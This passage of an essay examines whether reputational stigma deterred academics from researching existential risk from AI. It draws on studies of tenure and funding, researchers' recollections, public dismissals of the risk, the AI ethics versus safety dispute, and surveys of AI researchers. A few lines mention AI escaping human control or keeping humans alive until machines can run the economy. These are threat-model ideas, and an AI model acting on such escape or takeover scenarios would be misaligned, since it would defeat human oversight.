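| At least one new link, no new chemical | 11.00 | 69% |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 58% |

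They had no data on failures, but they judged that risky projects were unlikely to do this well. If so, the safe choice is rational for someone worried about her job. They suggested that scientists who take the risk anyway are hoping for an extraordinary success, and prizewinners' articles did contain more of the risky links. Some of those winners, though, may have taken risks because a prize had already made them secure.

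Chemists concentrated on familiar topics even though nearly all the alternatives were respectable chemistry. Scientists normally neglect most of what they could study, so the small number of professors working on existential risk from AI is weak evidence of stigma.

### Whether tenure makes people bolder

If fear for their jobs keeps academics on safe topics, they should take more risks once they have tenure. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines, including computer science, for the five years before and after they received tenure between 2012 and 2015. On average, people published more each year until just before tenure. Output then fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, and held steady in the other disciplines.

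Researchers became more adventurous after getting tenure. Tripodi and colleagues called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that rarely appear together. The share of novel papers rose after tenure while the share of highly cited ones fell, which is roughly what we'd expect if people were taking bigger risks. About two-thirds of the newly tenured researchers began at least one new topic within five years, and about a third dropped an old one, but almost all of them kept working on at least one earlier topic.

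It is less clear that tenure caused the change. Growth in publications stopped abruptly around tenure, whether that came six years after the doctorate or fourteen, and comparison groups outside the tenure system had no such break. Novelty, however, rose without an obvious break, perhaps because academics take up new topics as they gain experience. But tenure could also produce a gradual rise, since a new project may take several years to publish. The two-thirds figure is similarly hard to interpret, because academics may add topics at about that rate in any five-year period.

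A more serious gap for studying stigma is that everyone in the sample got tenure. The sample therefore leaves out assistant professors who lost their posts for taking up a disreputable topic and doctoral students whose supervisors talked them out of one. Reference lists can also show that a paper is unusual, but not that colleagues thought it was ridiculous.

My best guess from these data is only that tenure lets professors branch out from their existing work.

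A machine learning professor who won tenure in 2012 might well have added a topic, but probably one that her students and collaborators could already help with. Such a small change may do her little harm. Among the roughly 5,000 academics who started a new topic, papers on that topic were more often highly cited than their later papers on old topics. However, this comparison also leaves out failed attempts, because it only covers academics who published on their new topic.

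Even tenured professors depend on grants that come up for renewal every few years. Evans, who co-wrote the chemistry study, suggested in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) that funders could support individual scientists independently of any project, so that each scientist could spread risk across several projects.

*Incentives and Creativity in the Academic Life Sciences* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished ones who relied on government grants. The institute, a US charity, supports scientists for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The government grants had shorter review cycles and were less forgiving. The Hughes scientists went on to publish nearly twice as many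 papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published more flops, and their work moved into newer subjects.

The institute chooses people it expects to do well, and weighting the comparison group to resemble them couldn't adjust for promise that only the institute's judges had noticed. Its scientists also get generous budgets and considerable prestige, and the prestige might itself protect someone with a strange idea. So it's uncertain how much of the effect comes from tolerance of failure. Still, the result suggests that scientists with secure jobs may stay cautious because they need to win their next grant.

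### Topics with a bad name

The most direct evidence on stigma comes from a survey about unidentified anomalous phenomena, the official term for UFOs, which have an even worse reputation as a topic than existential risk from AI. Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell got answers from 1,460 tenured and tenure-track US academics at 144 research universities, according to The Register's *Nearly 1 in 5 academics admit close encounters of the anomalous kind* (2023). Only 4% had done research related to the subject, but more than a third had some interest in doing so, as Scimex's *Is it time for scientists to look closer at mysterious things* reported. 43% said they would be more likely to take it up if a reputable scholar in their discipline did, and 55% said they would be more likely to if there were funding.

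The gap between 4% and a third may not be due to stigma, because an academic can tick "some interest" without committing to anything. A third of them might say the same about volcanoes. The people who answered were also probably more curious about UFOs than those who didn't.

In a 2024 follow-up, roughly 28% of respondents said they might vote against a colleague's tenure because of such research, including some who thought the topic deserved study, according to ExplorersWeb's *UFOs*. One respondent wished the researchers luck with their own tenure cases, although they had only sent out a questionnaire. The 28% figure is close to a direct estimate of q(n) for one topic, but the danger to a candidate may be greater than it suggests. If five colleagues chosen at random judge a tenure case, the chance that at least one belongs to the 28% is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. However, these respondents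 said only that they might vote against tenure, and a candidate can survive one hostile vote.

Tenure seems to do little to reduce this kind of fear. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* reports a survey of 470 professors about ten conclusions that many of their colleagues consider taboo. Tenured professors reported censoring themselves as much as untenured ones did, and were as afraid of the consequences, including dismissal. Professors who were more confident that a taboo conclusion was true also censored themselves more, so the profession could look more united against these conclusions than it was.

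Most of the psychologists opposed punishing colleagues for their conclusions, but the fear of punishment may still be justified, because a hostile minority can do a lot of damage. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* describes a national survey of US faculty in which between 4% and 11% had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research. Depending on the question, between 6% and 36% supported measures such as condemning or investigating peers who made controversial claims. However, these disputes are mostly about morals and politics. Academics who dismissed existential risk from AI were more likely to consider the idea foolish than wicked, and people may fear ridicule less than outrage.

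In 2003 some members of the US Congress tried to withdraw funding from studies of sexual behaviour, and a conservative group listed researchers whose grants it objected to. For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers caught up in the controversy and surveyed 82 to find out how it had changed their work. About half now removed controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Around a tenth said the episode had strengthened their commitment to the work.

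Kempner's study had no comparison group, and the threat came from politicians who could cut off money. But if academics respond to scorn from colleagues in the same way, some of those worried about existential risk from AI would have continued the technical work under another name. A search for papers that mention extinction would miss that work. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz had earlier interviewed 41 researchers, including some computer scientists. The researchers felt more constrained by informal pressures than by formal rules, and some had discovered an unwritten limit only by crossing it. Interviews on that scale can't establish how common this is.

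### When only the alarming part is suspect

Even when a topic is respectable, its most alarming conclusions can be hard to accept as respectable science. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for a frightening result than for a mild one. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, but left out the possibility that ice would flow faster from Greenland and Antarctica in future. Soon afterwards, individual scientists estimated a rise of up to two metres.

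Brysse and colleagues also interviewed ozone and ice-sheet scientists between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that for many scenarios the scientists' best guesses had been worse than the figures in the IPCC's report. He thought they feared crying wolf. Ozone researchers had reason to fear this, because in February 1992 NASA scientists had warned that a hole might open over the Arctic that spring, but the weather turned warmer than expected and no hole opened. Newspapers accused NASA of spreading panic, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

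Brysse and her co-authors doubt that such attacks explain all of scientists' caution, since it appears in many countries and predates some of the fiercest campaigns. They put more weight on scientists' ideal of restraint, which makes dramatic claims feel unscientific even when nobody is threatening the person making them. A scientist who holds that ideal might avoid talking about extinction and sincerely deny being afraid of anyone.

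The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) questioned this account, arguing that scientists prefer what they can quantify to what they can describe only in words. That explanation fits the ice sheets at least as well, because the IPCC's authors had no model of ice flow that they trusted. The case for a bias also relies on a few predictions picked with hindsight, and the IPCC's first report had predicted too much warming. Shanklin's remark is better evidence of concern for credibility, but it's one man's account. Similarly, a computer scientist who declined to estimate the chance of extinction might be protecting her reputation, or she might think that it can't be honestly estimated.

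### How much of this applies to AI

Changing topic should be easier in AI than in most of these fields. Researchers publish mainly at conferences, which accept or reject a paper within months, and many projects need a few computers and one student instead of a specialised laboratory. A professor can try out a topic with a single paper and go back to her old work if it fails. The drawback of this fast pace is that a student who has to produce several papers before graduating will want a topic with established tests and a quick route to a result, and early alignment research had few of either.

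AI researchers can leave academia for jobs at companies, an option that a sociologist or a UFO enthusiast lacks, so a young researcher probably loses much less by changing topic in AI. But this doesn't help a professor who wants to stay a professor, and each departure may leave her with one fewer colleague who takes the risk seriously.

AI researchers have also changed topic on a large scale, with little stigma. In 2012 a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field began to abandon older statistical methods for deep learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) traces the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine learning venues in the decade before the contest. Those who had succeeded with the old methods adapted more slowly and were cited less as a result. Those who gained most moved towards deep learning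 while keeping some connection to what they already knew.

Established scientists were slow to take up deep learning, even though it soon had money, jobs and clear evidence of success. Most senior AI researchers would probably have been slow to take up alignment too, even without any stigma. Stigma can explain only the additional delay, and disbelief and the shortage of problems that a student could finish also explain part of that.

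## Researchers' own accounts of hostility, and the published attacks

David Krueger took up deep learning soon after it won the 2012 image recognition contest, because the result alarmed him. He had signed up for an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won, and it convinced him that human-level AI might be a couple of decades away instead of a century. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, then one of the best places in the world to study deep learning. He thought the experts there might have good reasons not to worry about extinction, might be looking forward to machines replacing people, or might not have considered the question, and he says most hadn't considered it.

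Krueger, now a professor, has described in unusual detail how other machine learning researchers treated him for fearing human extinction from AI. He wrote most of this account a decade later, after many of them had come to agree with him.

### From mockery to politeness

Krueger kept quiet at first because he didn't know how people would react. Then, over drinks, a labmate asked the table what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said it would eat the earth, and that it was hard to predict much after that. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, and his attempt to explain didn't help. His colleagues plainly found the idea outlandish, but he had opened with a startling prediction, so the story is weak evidence of how they would have treated a careful argument.

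The subject came up more often after Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, said people worried because they read too much science fiction. He sent the research group's mailing list a radio interview in which he had played down the danger, and an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. Krueger told the whole list that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio, who changed his mind about the danger in 2023.

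Krueger remembers that in those years virtually everyone he talked to about the risk mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fearmongering. But he was more optimistic in an email he sent at the time and has since published, writing that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". Bengio, a famous professor, replied eleven times to Krueger, then a master's student, which suggests that he took him fairly seriously. Their disagreement didn't prevent Krueger from going on to do a doctorate in Bengio's laboratory.

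By about 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had come out by then, and a leading machine learning conference had held its first workshop on the subject. Krueger would tell strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would reply that this was cool and describe their own work, on computer vision for example. If he asked whether they worried about AI destroying the world, they would say not really. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult, changing the subject to avoid hearing about his strange beliefs.

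Lack of interest would also explain these conversations. Most people at a conference care mainly about their own research, and Krueger says they gave his topic about as much respect as any other. If so, they no longer held the topic against him but still didn't want to work on it. This counts against the reputational explanation, because anyone kept out only by scorn should have started working on the topic once the scorn ended.

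Krueger's memory of the improvement agrees with what he wrote at the time. He commented around 2016 on a forum post by V_V (2016), *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, reporting "tremendous progress" in the machine learning community's attitude and saying that Bengio and two other prominent sceptics, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, had all shifted their views. When another reader asked about six years later whether the progress had continued, he said it had, at about the rate he'd expected or a bit faster. The worst period he describes was therefore short, from about 2013 to 2015, when alignment research offered a machine learning professor very little to do.

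### Critch's hundred people

Andrew Critch, Krueger's co-author on the 2020 research agenda about human extinction, reported more such experiences in *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* (2022). He wrote that he and around 100 people he knew had tried to talk to mainstream intellectuals and institutions about the risk, who had ignored them or scoffed. At least 30 had decided as a result that mainstream institutions were ignorant and untrustworthy. Critch wanted to talk them out of this, arguing that AI had changed, so someone who had dismissed a worry five or ten years earlier might now listen.

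This count covers only Critch's acquaintances, many of whom he met at events close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. People who raised the worry once, were laughed at and went back to their old research don't go to those events, so he is less likely to have counted them. He doesn't say how many of the hundred were academics, how many met scorn rather than silence, or whether any of them lost anything by speaking.

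Readers of his post disagreed about what the experiences meant. One said that young people who set out to change big institutions are nearly always disappointed, whatever their cause. Critch replied that AI was different because the technology kept changing the debate. Another reader said that a hundred people each giving a talk to the head of their university, then seething when it went badly, was not a serious attempt at persuasion. He estimated that the movement had spent about 90% of its money and labour on its own research institutes. Others answered that Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent two years writing for a general audience and that his institute had run public conferences. But those efforts weren't aimed at professors of machine learning, so some senior scientists may have stayed away from the field partly because nobody made them a good case for joining it.

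The attitude Critch describes could also have worsened the field's reputation, as isolation had done for cold fusion. Someone who has decided that universities are hopeless won't apply to work in one, which leaves fewer academics to vouch for the topic.

### What senior researchers remember

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. Krueger hoped this would settle whether serious people worried about it, but researchers around Krueger dismissed Russell as "good old-fashioned AI", a name for the methods that came before machine learning. Julian Schwinger's biographers had similarly explained his interest in cold fusion by his character. The complaint about Russell had some substance, though, because deep learning researchers could reasonably doubt that a specialist in other methods knew how fast theirs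 would improve. But his main argument, about what happens when a machine pursues a badly chosen objective, applies to any method, so they had less reason to ignore it.

Before existential risk from AI became a fashionable subject, the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Russell while researching the social effects of AI. Its published notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), include his explanation of his colleagues' indifference. According to the notes, some researchers still considered the problem less than serious because it had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the field that usually lacked technical credentials. Others heard any warning as an attack on AI by people who feared technology. Most were busy with near-term problems and would have had to take time away from them.

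According to the notes, however, the key obstacle was that researchers had no technical framework to work in. Russell suggested sending about a dozen of them on a retreat for a week or two. They might then need a few years to publish a framework and get useful results, after which government agencies might fund a full research programme. He thought earlier funding was conceivable but unlikely.

GiveWell's summary of what Russell said is probably the best single piece of testimony on the question, even though it isn't a transcript. Russell had a named chair, wanted more people to take the risk seriously, and was speaking before anyone knew how the argument would turn out. He thought the subject did have a bad reputation, but he considered the shortage of tractable problems a bigger obstacle. He also recalled running a workshop in the late 1990s and concluding from it that most people in the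 field weren't interested in the long-term effects of major advances. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had not yet founded their institutes, so any embarrassment those groups later caused can't explain that lack of interest.

Five years later Russell was less patient. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he wrote that well-known researchers had resorted to "various forms of denial". Some had told him that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. A major report on the prospects for AI up to 2030 had said, without giving evidence, that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell suspected tribalism, the urge to defend the field against people who seem to be attacking it. He may be right, but he was guessing at the motives of people he was arguing with. He didn't report any harm to himself, and the BBC chose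 him to give its Reith Lectures in 2021.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, told TIME in 2023 that he used to raise the subject with job applicants to see how they would react, because many people found it "completely bonkers". He also said that Hinton and Bengio had both thought him "pretty crazy". But they were reacting to his forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, which they could have doubted without finding the danger ridiculous.

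Legg's story suggests that researchers may have looked down on talk of human-level AI whether the speaker hoped for it or feared it. Krueger made a similar point about the field's history in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 *New Scientist* article. He wrote that after several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and narrowed their aims to specific tasks. When outsiders raised the question again, he wrote, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant, though in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves. If he is right, some of the hostility toward people who worried about human-level AI came from the field's earlier failed promises, and optimists faced it too. Legg still won a prize for a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence".

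People who did the dismissing have written less about it. One exception is Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher. In *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, he recalls representing Google at a dinner OpenAI held to discuss its language model GPT-2. He went because he believed the model posed no serious risk and wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2 for the wrong reasons, since it was harmless only because it was incompetent. He also thinks those who worried about later systems had the better argument. The dinner was about harm in general, not extinction. He voiced his disagreement in person, and nothing in his account suggests that he was protecting his reputation.

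### No lost post on record

Neither these accounts nor the published attacks contain a specific example of anyone losing a post, grant, promotion or tenure case for worrying about extinction, and no such case seems to be publicly documented.

Researchers' silence about ruined careers is weaker evidence than it looks, because hiring committees rarely explain their decisions and letters of recommendation are confidential. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the committee disliked her topic or thought she had too few papers. The people with the worst experiences are also the least likely to write about them. Suppose 20 doctoral students raised existential risk from AI in 2013, and five lost their supervisors' support and left research. Later interviews with the other 15 would reveal mockery but no ruined careers.

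The same problem can exaggerate the hostility. Students whose supervisors did not object have little reason to say so publicly, so nobody knows how typical Krueger's first two years were. Memory may also distort the accounts, because researchers who believe events have vindicated them have a reason to remember being treated badly, and their critics have a reason to forget it.

The accounts show that talk of extinction drew ridicule in at least one leading group for at least a few years. In the inequality V + M > q(n) × L, they are evidence that q(n) was well above zero, but they provide almost no evidence about L, the size of the loss. The UFO researchers asked academics directly whether they might vote against a colleague's tenure. If anyone has asked computer science professors the same question about a candidate who writes about extinction, their answers would be better evidence than another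 dozen anecdotes.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Young researchers could also learn from the newspapers what famous researchers thought. Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he moved to the Chinese company Baidu. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* contrasts him with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and quotes him as seeing no "realistic path" to that outcome from the systems he was building. Robohub's copy of the interview is dated 27 February 2015.

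The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* gives a longer version of Ng's best-known remark on the subject (UFAI is an old abbreviation for "unfriendly AI"). He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016, where he was more concerned about unemployment, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

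Bengio gave a fuller explanation on 29 January 2016, in an interview with Knight (2016), *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* He said people were grossly overestimating progress in AI. Machines learned slowly and narrowly, from millions of examples, and nobody was building programs that could rewrite themselves. The public, he said, had seen a few impressive demonstrations and connected them with science fiction. When Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences, Bengio said "Absolutely", but he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

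Both men were arguing about timing, and neither insulted the people who worked on the problem. Ng's argument closely matches one of the rival explanations, that there was nothing useful to do yet. As a measure of progress, Bengio said a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and sensibly answer any question about it, which he thought was still far off. Language models could do this within about seven years, and by then he had changed his mind. If he had only been guarding his reputation, he would have had less reason to change it when the machines improved.

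Russell replied to Ng that when to start work on a danger depends on how long preparation will take as well as how far away the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars was misleading, because nobody was trying to fill Mars with people, whereas companies were spending huge sums to build more capable AI. A closer comparison, in his view, would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

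A joke can still do unintended damage. A student could repeat the line about Mars without knowing the argument behind it, much as people once repeated that cold fusion was "pseudoscience". She would learn from the line what the head of a large laboratory thought of the topic, and perhaps what he would think of her application.

The rudest attacks of this period were aimed mostly at people outside the field. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, compared Musk and Hawking's fears with those of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. According to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*, a Washington think tank gave its joking "Luddite award" to a loose group of AI "alarmists", including both men. A 2016 editorial in *Nature* defended their "legitimate concerns". Etzioni also cited a survey of experts to argue that the field wasn't worried. MIT Technology Review's *Yes,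 We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that many prominent AI experts had recognised the possibility. It pointed out that Ernest Rutherford had called atomic energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Such mockery did little harm to Musk or Hawking, neither of whom needed a research grant. It may have mattered more to a computer scientist who privately agreed with them and didn't want her colleagues to think she got her ideas from celebrities.

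### Science fiction

The charge that the worry is science fiction comes closest to stigma, because a critic can make it without looking at any argument. In May 2023, soon after Hinton began to warn about AI, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), wrote that it was important to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wanted people to focus on the problems AI was already causing. The complaint was common among scholars before ChatGPT made the subject famous. Several experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) blamed Hollywood and novelists for the public's idea of AI. One said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because the stories about it are vivid, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

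Vivid dangers do get more attention than dull ones, so readers have reason to discount some of their alarm. But the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it's true. Russell answered the related charge of ignorance by listing people who had raised concerns about intelligent machines, including Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, who founded much of the field.

Bengio's version of the charge in 2016 was better than most because he explained which step from film to reality he thought was missing. That kind of criticism is ordinary scientific disagreement, whereas a critic who only mentions the film teaches colleagues that the topic is embarrassing without explaining why.

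### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023 *Nature*, which seven years earlier had defended people worried about AI, ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial made the charge of fearmongering that Price objected to. It also compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues, and said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

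Price and Connelly replied within a month in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Both had led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the editorial had in effect called their own work unconstructive. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, and noted that a sister centre at Cambridge had studied both kinds of risk since 2016. They also argued that the two are connected. For example, if algorithms that hook people on their devices are adding to a mental health crisis, society will cope less well with every other threat. They were most troubled that such an influential journal had dismissed a possible catastrophe without the expertise to rule it out.

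*Nature* printed a letter from the two critics in October, as Price later recorded, although a scientist who read that editorial could reasonably have concluded that the journal would be unreceptive to a paper on extinction. Price published a longer version in another peer-reviewed journal the following year. Cold fusion researchers in 1990 had more difficulty getting published.

Others made the case against the 2023 extinction statement without attacking anyone's motives. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the company leaders who signed it thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should close their data centres at once and hand them over to governments. Since they weren't doing so, they presumably didn't think the danger was that close, and pandemics and nuclear war were more urgent. A signatory could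 answer that a danger ten years off also needs work now. But scientists who want a topic to be respectable have to accept a good deal of criticism of their arguments.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, was the most thorough statement of the distraction argument. Three of its four authors belonged to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio had founded. The essay described extinction by a superintelligent machine as possible but extremely unlikely. It argued that AI depends on people for its power stations, chips and cables, and so would have every reason to keep us alive until machines could run the entire economy. Reaching that point would take a long time, and people could intervene at each step.

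Critics compared the case for acting on AI risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Price accepts this as a fair objection to acting on tiny probabilities, but says it's irrelevant here because AI experts' estimates of the chance of disaster are far from tiny.

Richards and colleagues also argued that attention is limited, since governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can't study everything. Some measures also conflict. For instance, a ban on publishing powerful models might keep one from escaping human control, but would make it harder to inspect models or break up monopolies.

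### AI ethics against AI safety

The distraction charge stems from a quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics deals mainly with harm from present systems, such as biased decisions, false information and invasions of privacy. Many researchers in the field see AI safety, or at least the part of it concerned with extinction, as a rival. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, had thought the two names meant much the same thing until he learned that the communities "despise each other".

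The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. One of them, Meredith Whittaker, called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". Häggström acknowledges that he works mostly on the safety side. The difference may reflect the two sides' circumstances rather than their character, since safety had been gaining attention rapidly and its researchers had little need to ask for silence.

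Whether safety takes money from ethics depends on how much total funding grows. Suppose the two fields split $100 million evenly, and alarm about extinction then cuts the share for ethics from 50% to 40%. If the total stays the same, ethics loses $10 million. If the alarm also raises the total to $150 million, ethics gets $60 million, which is $10 million more than before. Ethics breaks even at a total of $125 million.

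Häggström describes two early attempts to find out whether concern about AI safety draws support away from AI ethics. One tracked measures of attention and resources after the open letters of spring 2023, and ethics appeared to have gained over the rest of that year. The letters may not explain the gain, because ChatGPT was only a few months old and interest in everything to do with AI was rising. The other was an experiment in which people who read about safety concerns became more willing to support work on ethical problems.

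*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a much larger test by two political scientists in Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

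The extinction stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right, the same stories should have lowered people's ratings of present harms. The table gives the change relative to the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
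| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was clearly distinguishable from chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction argument. The fall of 0.42 in the impact rating came close, but it did not reappear in the larger repeat. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, regardless of what they had read.

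This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. It doesn't address what most worries academics, because the participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a department with one vacancy has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, also interprets the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

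An ethicist who loses a post to someone who studies extinction has a real grievance, and the resulting hostility is rivalry. Established fields often feud over posts without either becoming disreputable. The difference between rivalry and disrepute may not matter much to the extinction researcher, since a rival on the hiring committee can vote against her as effectively as someone who thinks she is a crank.

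Some researchers who worry about existential risk have also shown contempt for their critics. Häggström writes that ethicists' counterarguments tend to fail when examined, and then looks for psychological reasons why they persist. His opponents could fairly complain that he was explaining away their views, as Krueger's colleagues had done with Russell's.

### Cults and companies

Some critics attack the people who believe AI poses an existential risk. Price and Connelly discuss a *Washington Post* article of July 2023 about the spread of these fears at Stanford and other elite universities. The article traced the fears to thought experiments on the fringes of technology culture and quoted critics who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Critics usually direct this complaint at effective altruism, whose donors have paid for much of the work. Outsiders had some grounds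 for suspicion, because a small group of like-minded people were reading the same books, attending the same events and drawing salaries from the same few sources. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would have been. But the complaint doesn't fit Russell, who was asking his colleagues about the long-term effects of AI more than ten years before the movement had a name.

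Other critics call the fear a form of advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. The University of Washington news release *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, which presents a paper by academic ethicists, complains that industry leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" monopolise the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticises this argument step by step. It says a simpler explanation for the investment boom is that ChatGPT impressed people, and that the boom then made more people worry about what companies would build next. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, as could very abstract talk of extinction that openly belittles those harms.

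The advertising charge does not fit well with academics who warned of the risk before there was anything to sell. Krueger makes this point, adding that people now say "it's all hype" where they once said that real AI was too far off. By 2023, however, the heads of the largest AI companies had signed the extinction statement, so a professor who signed it appeared alongside them, and a sceptic could reasonably ask who benefited.

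The two charges are nearly opposites. Critics in 2014 portrayed the typical worrier as a crank with no credentials, and critics in 2023 as a spokesman for the world's most powerful companies. Perhaps the critics disapproved first and kept finding new reasons. It's at least as likely that different people were objecting to different things, because the group that talked about extinction had changed a great deal by 2023.

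### "Doomer"

The word "doomer" is now a common and mostly dismissive label for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. Krueger, describing the mailing-list argument, applies it to himself with some irony, and says that nobody used the word then but the feeling was similar. The label conflates an estimate of risk with a gloomy temperament, so people can use it to discuss the temperament instead of the estimate.

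Researchers can often avoid the label by leaving out their reasons. Richards and colleagues wrote that research associated with existential risk should continue. They approved of work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulation that no engineer intended, but said this work could be justified without mentioning extinction. A doctoral student who studied manipulative models at Mila in 2023 could have pleased both Bengio, who feared extinction, and colleagues who thought that fear misplaced, as long as she didn't tell those colleagues why she had chosen the topic.

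## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

Anonymous surveys can show views and reasons that AI researchers may hide from people who could affect their careers. They show less about what researchers gave up because of their colleagues, since hardly any surveys included questions about that.

### Anonymous opinion since 2016

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, all led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between June and August 2022, 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences took part, 17% of those contacted. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

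All respondents were asked to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Each also answered one of three questions directly about extinction. The table gives the results for 2023.

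| What the question asked about | Median answer | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, supposing high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI causing the same within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a higher median probability than those asked about extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers are clearly rough. They show little more than that about half of these researchers thought the chance was at least a few per cent.

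In 2016, when Andrew Ng was comparing the problem to overpopulation on Mars, the median probability that surveyed researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was already 5%. These anonymous answers were less dismissive than the best-known public remarks, as would be expected if researchers feared for their reputations. But sceptics may have been keener to talk to journalists, and a researcher who put the chance at 5% and the date in the 2060s may have seen no reason to speak up.

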